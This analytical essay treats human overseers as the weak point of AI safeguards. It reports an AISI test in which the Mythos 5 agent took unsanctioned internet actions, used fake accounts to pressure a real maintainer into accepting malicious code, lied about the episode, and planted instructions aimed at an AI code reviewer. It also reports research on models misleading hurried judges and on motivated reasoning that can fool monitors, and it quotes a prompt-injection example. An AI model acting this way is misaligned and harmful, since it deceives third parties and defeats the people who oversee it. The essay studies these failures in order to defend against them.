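The conditions favoured the attacker. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network during the attack, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than the designers intended. A criminal would need to get round the safeguards, gain initial access and avoid being noticed, all of which add to the cost.

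Phishing costs about 30 cents per click, on the figures from the German university experiment, but a click is only a possible first step, while the $168 bought control of a whole network. Nobody has measured what it costs to get from a click to the same result, so we can't yet say which route is cheaper. The cost of attacking machines has clearly fallen a long way, though.

The usual reply is that defenders can use the same models to find and fix software flaws. Once the easy flaws are gone, people may again be the easier target. This is a forecast, but attacks on cloud systems already lend it some support, since they rely on phone calls far more than on software flaws.

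However, repairs may not speed up soon. A week after detection, 60% to 70% of the flaws on the US government's list were still unpatched in every year Verizon examined, despite years of investment in faster patching. An organisation that cannot install the repairs it already has will not benefit from finding more flaws.

### Taking the decision away from one person

Live deception is hard to filter. Verizon describes attackers who flood an employee's inbox with junk mail, then contact the employee posing as a friendly help desk colleague and ask to share the screen. The attack may involve no malicious code for security software to detect, so the best defences are procedures that prevent one person under pressure from granting the request alone.

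An employee who gets an unusual request can check it by hanging up and calling the supposed sender on a number from the company directory, never one the caller supplied. This works even against a perfect voice clone, because the real person answers. The rule has to apply to the chief executive too, because the check fails if the employee makes an exception. Callers often claim that a matter is urgent or secret to get one.

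Suppose a pretext fools one employee in ten. If a request needs two approvers and they judge it independently, the pretext fools both only once in a hundred times. If the second approver trusts the first, the risk is still one in ten. The second approver therefore needs to check the request at its source, not just look at a form that a colleague has already signed.

A caller can talk an employee into reading out a password or a code from a text message. Physical security keys and passkeys, which are digital keys stored on the user's device, work only with the genuine website and give the employee nothing to read out. They don't help if the help desk will replace a key after one phone call, or if the employee logs in properly and then approves a malicious application. Companies therefore also need strict rules for resets and limits on who can approve new applications.

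The evidence for these procedures is mostly indirect, because neither Verizon nor Mandiant counts the frauds that a callback or a second approver has stopped. The best sign that technical controls matter is the fall in e-mail phishing from 22% of Mandiant's cases in 2022 to 6% in 2025. Kutscher attributes the fall to better automated controls and says that attackers turned to the telephone instead. But the German university's filter caught little, so filters may deserve less credit than he suggests.

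There is even less evidence that training works against phone calls. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Executive Edition* (2026) advises companies to teach help desk staff to recognise live deception and unauthorised reset requests. Verizon found that simulated attacks by phone or text message had a median success rate of about 2%, compared with 1.4% for e-mail, but the first figure comes from only 35 campaigns and the second from 8,395.

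Many organisations still lack basic controls. In one set of cloud systems that Verizon examined, 37% of organisations had an administrator account with no second login factor. The figure was 14% on Snowflake, a data storage service whose customers had suffered a wave of thefts through stolen accounts.

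## The people who supervise AI systems as targets

The procedures that stop fraud rely on a person who can refuse, such as a clerk who calls back or a second approver who checks the request. Many safeguards on AI also rely on such a person. An AI agent, which is a model that acts through tools such as a browser or a code repository, asks its user's permission before it deletes files. A programmer reads an agent's changes to a program before accepting them, and a company's staff review what a model did during a test. An agent's human overseers are the people who can approve, refuse or stop what it does.

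The argument that overseers are a weak point puts the AI system in the place of Schneier's attacker:

1. An agent with a goal keeps looking for ways to reach it.
2. Some ways are blocked by a technical barrier, others by a person who could say yes.
3. The agent takes whichever way works with the least effort.
4. As developers strengthen the technical barriers, the person becomes easier to move than the barrier.
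5. The overseer is then the weakest part of the safeguard.

In an old thought experiment, an AI that can only exchange text with its keeper talks the keeper into releasing it.

Step 4 has the same weakness as the maxim. It depends on how hard it is to manipulate people compared with breaking into machines, and models have become very good at breaking into machines. Step 3 is also weak, because a human fraudster has already decided to deceive people, whereas developers train their models not to. Supporting it therefore requires evidence that an agent would try to manipulate someone without being asked, as well as evidence that AI can persuade people.

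Oversight can also fail without the AI trying to manipulate or deceive anyone. An overseer can approve work that looks right but is wrong, or stop paying attention.

### An agent that pressed a software maintainer

The best evidence that an agent would try comes from a July 2026 test at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), in which agents had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to AISI's *Incident Report* of August 2026, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Most of the 19 were part of one long effort by Mythos 5.

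In that run, after permitted methods failed, the model targeted a public software project that it mistakenly assumed the test network used. It submitted malicious code to the project and used false identities to pressure the real maintainer, who decides what goes into the software, to accept it. An outside developer examined the code and warned that it was malicious. *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the model's reply to a maintainer: "I don't think your warning is fair." According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the model also called the problem an "honest mistake", pretended to correct it, and tried to add the malicious code again.

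The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

AISI had deliberately left internet access on and switched off the safeguards that normally block dangerous cyber activity. Nobody had told the agents to stay off the internet or to avoid deceiving people. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also prohibited the intended solution, which made the task nearly impossible. AISI accepts that its choices enabled the behaviour to some degree, and says it cannot tell from a few events how likely such behaviour is elsewhere. But the faulty instructions don't fully explain the behaviour, because agents also went out of bounds in some runs with correct instructions.

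This was an unprompted attempt to manipulate a gatekeeper, and it began after technical methods had failed, as the argument predicts. It is weaker evidence that agents prefer targeting people to targeting machines, because the model seems to have tried whatever was available. Anthropic examined the other eight Mythos 5 runs, and in six of them the model had repeatedly guessed at a computer's password, according to XenoSpectrum.

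Also, the maintainer was guarding a software project, not overseeing the model. AISI's staff were responsible for the model, and AISI does not report that any agent tried to deceive them. An agent that will lie to a stranger who is in its way might also lie to its overseer, but training may make models more deferential to the people they work for, and this incident did not test that.

The refusal is also little reassurance, because an agent can try again. If a reviewer catches 95% of harmful requests, an agent that makes 20 independent attempts has about a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of getting at least one past the reviewer. In practice the attempts are not independent, because a reviewer who has caught someone once will be more careful with them. False identities remove some of that protection, since each new one has no record. They can also provide a fake second opinion. Mythos 5 used a false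 account to vouch for its own code, which undermines any rule that relies on two people judging separately.

### Telling the model that its target was real

During the test, Mythos 5 called the people it was attacking "personas", as if they were part of the exercise. If it had just made a mistake, better information should have stopped it.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this at AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. On long tasks, software periodically replaces the record of a model's work with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code, added facts showing that the maintainer was a real and unrelated person, and let the model continue in a simulation. The model still attacked every time, even with as many as 16 additions. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of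 25 trials. With so few trials, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%.

The researchers also questioned the model separately about the same situation. After about four additions, it usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, yet it went on attacking when it resumed the task. An overseer who asks an agent whether its plan is acceptable may therefore get the right answer but learn little about what the agent will do.

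Anthropic published its own analysis, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), on the same day as AISI's. Anthropic called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty" and had not seen such social engineering against real people in any earlier incident or internal test, according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026). When Anthropic replayed the run from early points, Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time, but only 13% of the time when the company added a remark about possible harm to real people to the model's reasoning up to that point.

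This result seems to conflict with AISI's, but the edits differed in timing and in kind. AISI added facts about the target when the malicious code was almost ready to send. Anthropic's edit came earlier and put the possible harm directly into the model's reasoning. Late edits did little in Anthropic's replays too. Once the attack was well under way, the model stopped by itself in 2% of replays, and in 5% when the transcript showed that the developers were real. Anthropic suggests that "momentum" builds up. If so, overseers should review an agent's plan before the agent starts, because correcting the agent halfway may not work.

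### Whether newer models behave better

Järviniemi and colleagues also put eight models through 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges, to see whether they would attack outsiders. They recorded how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the task, and the main reason in its reasoning when it held back:

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for holding back |
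| --- | --- | --- |
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Anthropic's models after Mythos 5 did much better. OpenAI's got worse, going from 0% for GPT-5.5 to 7% and then 32%. GPT-5.5's 0% may partly reflect limited ability, since the reasons it gave for holding back were mostly practical obstacles. GPT-6 Astra's figure is hard to interpret because the model correctly stated in 89% of its trials that its tool results were fabricated, and it might act differently on the real internet.

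The good results are open to a similar doubt. Mythos 5 noted in only 2% of trials that it might be in a test of its alignment, meaning whether it acts as intended, while the newer Anthropic models did so much more often. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic thinks better training may have contributed to the improvement, while AISI cannot rule out that the models behaved well because they recognised a test. Both explanations may be true, and the published data cannot separate them.

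The newer models also seem better at not starting an attack than at abandoning one already under way. When AISI had them take over Mythos 5's work just before the malicious submission, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 often made that submission, though they almost never reached that point in the 100 challenges. Only Opus 5.5 never attacked. An agent that takes over another's unfinished work may need as much supervision as the agent that started it.

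### Output that only looks right

An overseer can also approve bad work when nobody is pressuring them. Developers often have people judge a model's answers, then train the model to make the answers they liked more likely. This teaches the model to be correct only as far as the judges can recognise correctness, because a wrong answer that looks right to them earns the same reward as a right one.

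Wen and colleagues measured the effect in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They gave people a few minutes per answer to judge a model's work before and after training of this kind. The training made the model more convincing but no more accurate. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points on questions about a long text and by 18 points on programming tasks. Those models are now old and the judges were short of time, but people who oversee current agents are often short of time too, and have much more to read.

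Reading the model's reasoning as well as its output may not be enough, as the AISI investigation shows. Järviniemi and colleagues asked the models whether the maintainer was real and listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument in the answers. For example, Mythos 5 took a file for an AI coding assistant in the project as a sign that the maintainer was an AI agent, though human programmers routinely use such assistants. Every invalid argument the researchers found favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, and that conclusion allowed the attack to continue.

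They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect it comes from training that rewards finished tasks, but they had no access to the training data and regard their evidence as indirect. Whatever the cause, an overseer who reads the record finds a calm explanation of why the action is harmless. In other cases, the record contains no warning at all. Explicit reasoning about harm appeared in only 11% to 57% of the attacks, depending on the model.

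### Approval without attention

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It is partly a reasonable response to experience. Suppose an agent asks for permission 50 times a day and one request in 2,000 is harmful. The overseer sees a harmful request about once every 40 working days. Somebody who approves everything unread is right 99.95% of the time and saves hours. Schneier saw the same problem in Windows Vista, whose users learned to click away its permission prompts. Better-behaved agents make the problem worse, because they give the overseer even less reason to read the requests.

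Overseers may also not be watching. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch its test as it ran. The unsanctioned behaviour took place between 25 and 28 July, and staff discovered it on the 28th because general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a system. They then contained the incident in about an hour. Bot Mutiny mentions a slower case, in which one of Anthropic's models sent Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved homicide during a test. The police complained of a two-month delay in detecting and reporting it.

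Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively, and to enable those people to remain aware of automation bias. The duties for high-risk systems apply from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system, under an amendment that The National Law Review covered in July 2026.

Awareness is a modest remedy because it relies on the overseer trying harder, much as security training relies on employees being more suspicious, and the overseer still gets 50 requests a day. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other bodily features, Article 14 also generally requires two people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. This change in procedure should help more, provided that the second person really checks.

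AISI changed its procedures too. It is building monitoring that can block an out-of-scope action as it happens, and has committed to running such tests without internet access until it has stronger controls. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) argues that test environments have to prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

### Putting an AI in the overseer's place

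An AI overseer would not get bored and could read every request, but it might be easier to fool than a human. Schneier and Raghavan imagine a customer at a drive-through restaurant who orders a burger and then tells the worker to ignore previous instructions and hand over the contents of the cash drawer. No worker would do it, but language models fall for similar prompt injections.

Schneier and Raghavan conclude that current models are "far more gullible than people", and they explain the difference by several layers of human defence. People have instincts about what is normal and what is risky, learn whom to trust from repeated dealings with others, and tend to reconsider when something feels wrong. Employers also train them in procedures, including when to ask a manager. A language model receives its operator's commands and a stranger's text through the same channel, and it tends to give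 an answer when a worker would go and ask.

Prompt injection therefore works on a model much as a pretext works on a person, by making a bad request seem to belong to the situation. In his 2000 essay, Schneier thought such attacks were worse against computers because a program does not look for corroboration. Models can now look for it, but they do not always draw the right conclusion from what they find. In AISI's simulations, Mythos 5 examined a site's security certificate to work out whether it was dealing with the real GitHub, which hosts many software projects. It sometimes concluded that the site was real and sometimes that everything, including the certificate, was simulated.

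The comparison is probably too kind to people. Schneier and Raghavan admit that people are fooled all the time, and their example of a caller who posed as a police officer to restaurants shows how badly the human layers can fail. They also call prompt injection "an unsolvable problem" but later write that nobody knows whether a model immune to it is possible, which is easier to defend. One reader of the essay objected that ordinary social engineering may start to work on models as they come to resemble people more closely.

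Developers can also train models against these attacks and measure the result. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, the model matched or outperformed its predecessor, Opus 5, on every reported prompt injection test. These are the developer's own tests, and a model that improves on its predecessor can still be vulnerable. Without its production safeguards, Opus 5.5 also refused openly malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison, so a model that resists hidden instructions may still comply with harmful requests made openly.

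An AI reviewer still has the advantage that a developer can test it on thousands of deceptive messages before relying on it, which would be impossible with a clerk. But every copy of the reviewer has the same weaknesses, so a message that fools one copy will probably fool many, whereas a pretext that fools one clerk may fail with the next. An attacker can reuse such a message like an exploit for popular software.

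An agent might also try this without human help. XenoSpectrum reports that in five of the eight other Mythos 5 runs, the model expected an AI to review its code and tried to plant instructions to influence the review.

How well an AI overseer does may depend on what it judges. Anthropic said that the safeguards on Fable 5, its general release model, would have flagged the attack on the maintainer immediately if they had been on. But Järviniemi and colleagues note that in a similar incident at Anthropic, one of its monitors would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour because the model's faulty reasoning would have justified it. A monitor that judges an agent by its actions, and gives little weight to its explanation, should be harder to mislead in this way.

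For the drive-through, Schneier and Raghavan suggest an AI trained narrowly to take food orders, which passes anything else to a manager. If oversight worked the same way, an AI reviewer would approve routine requests and send unusual ones to a person, who would have fewer requests to read and a better reason to read them carefully. But a manipulative agent would then gain most by making its request look routine, so that no person saw it.
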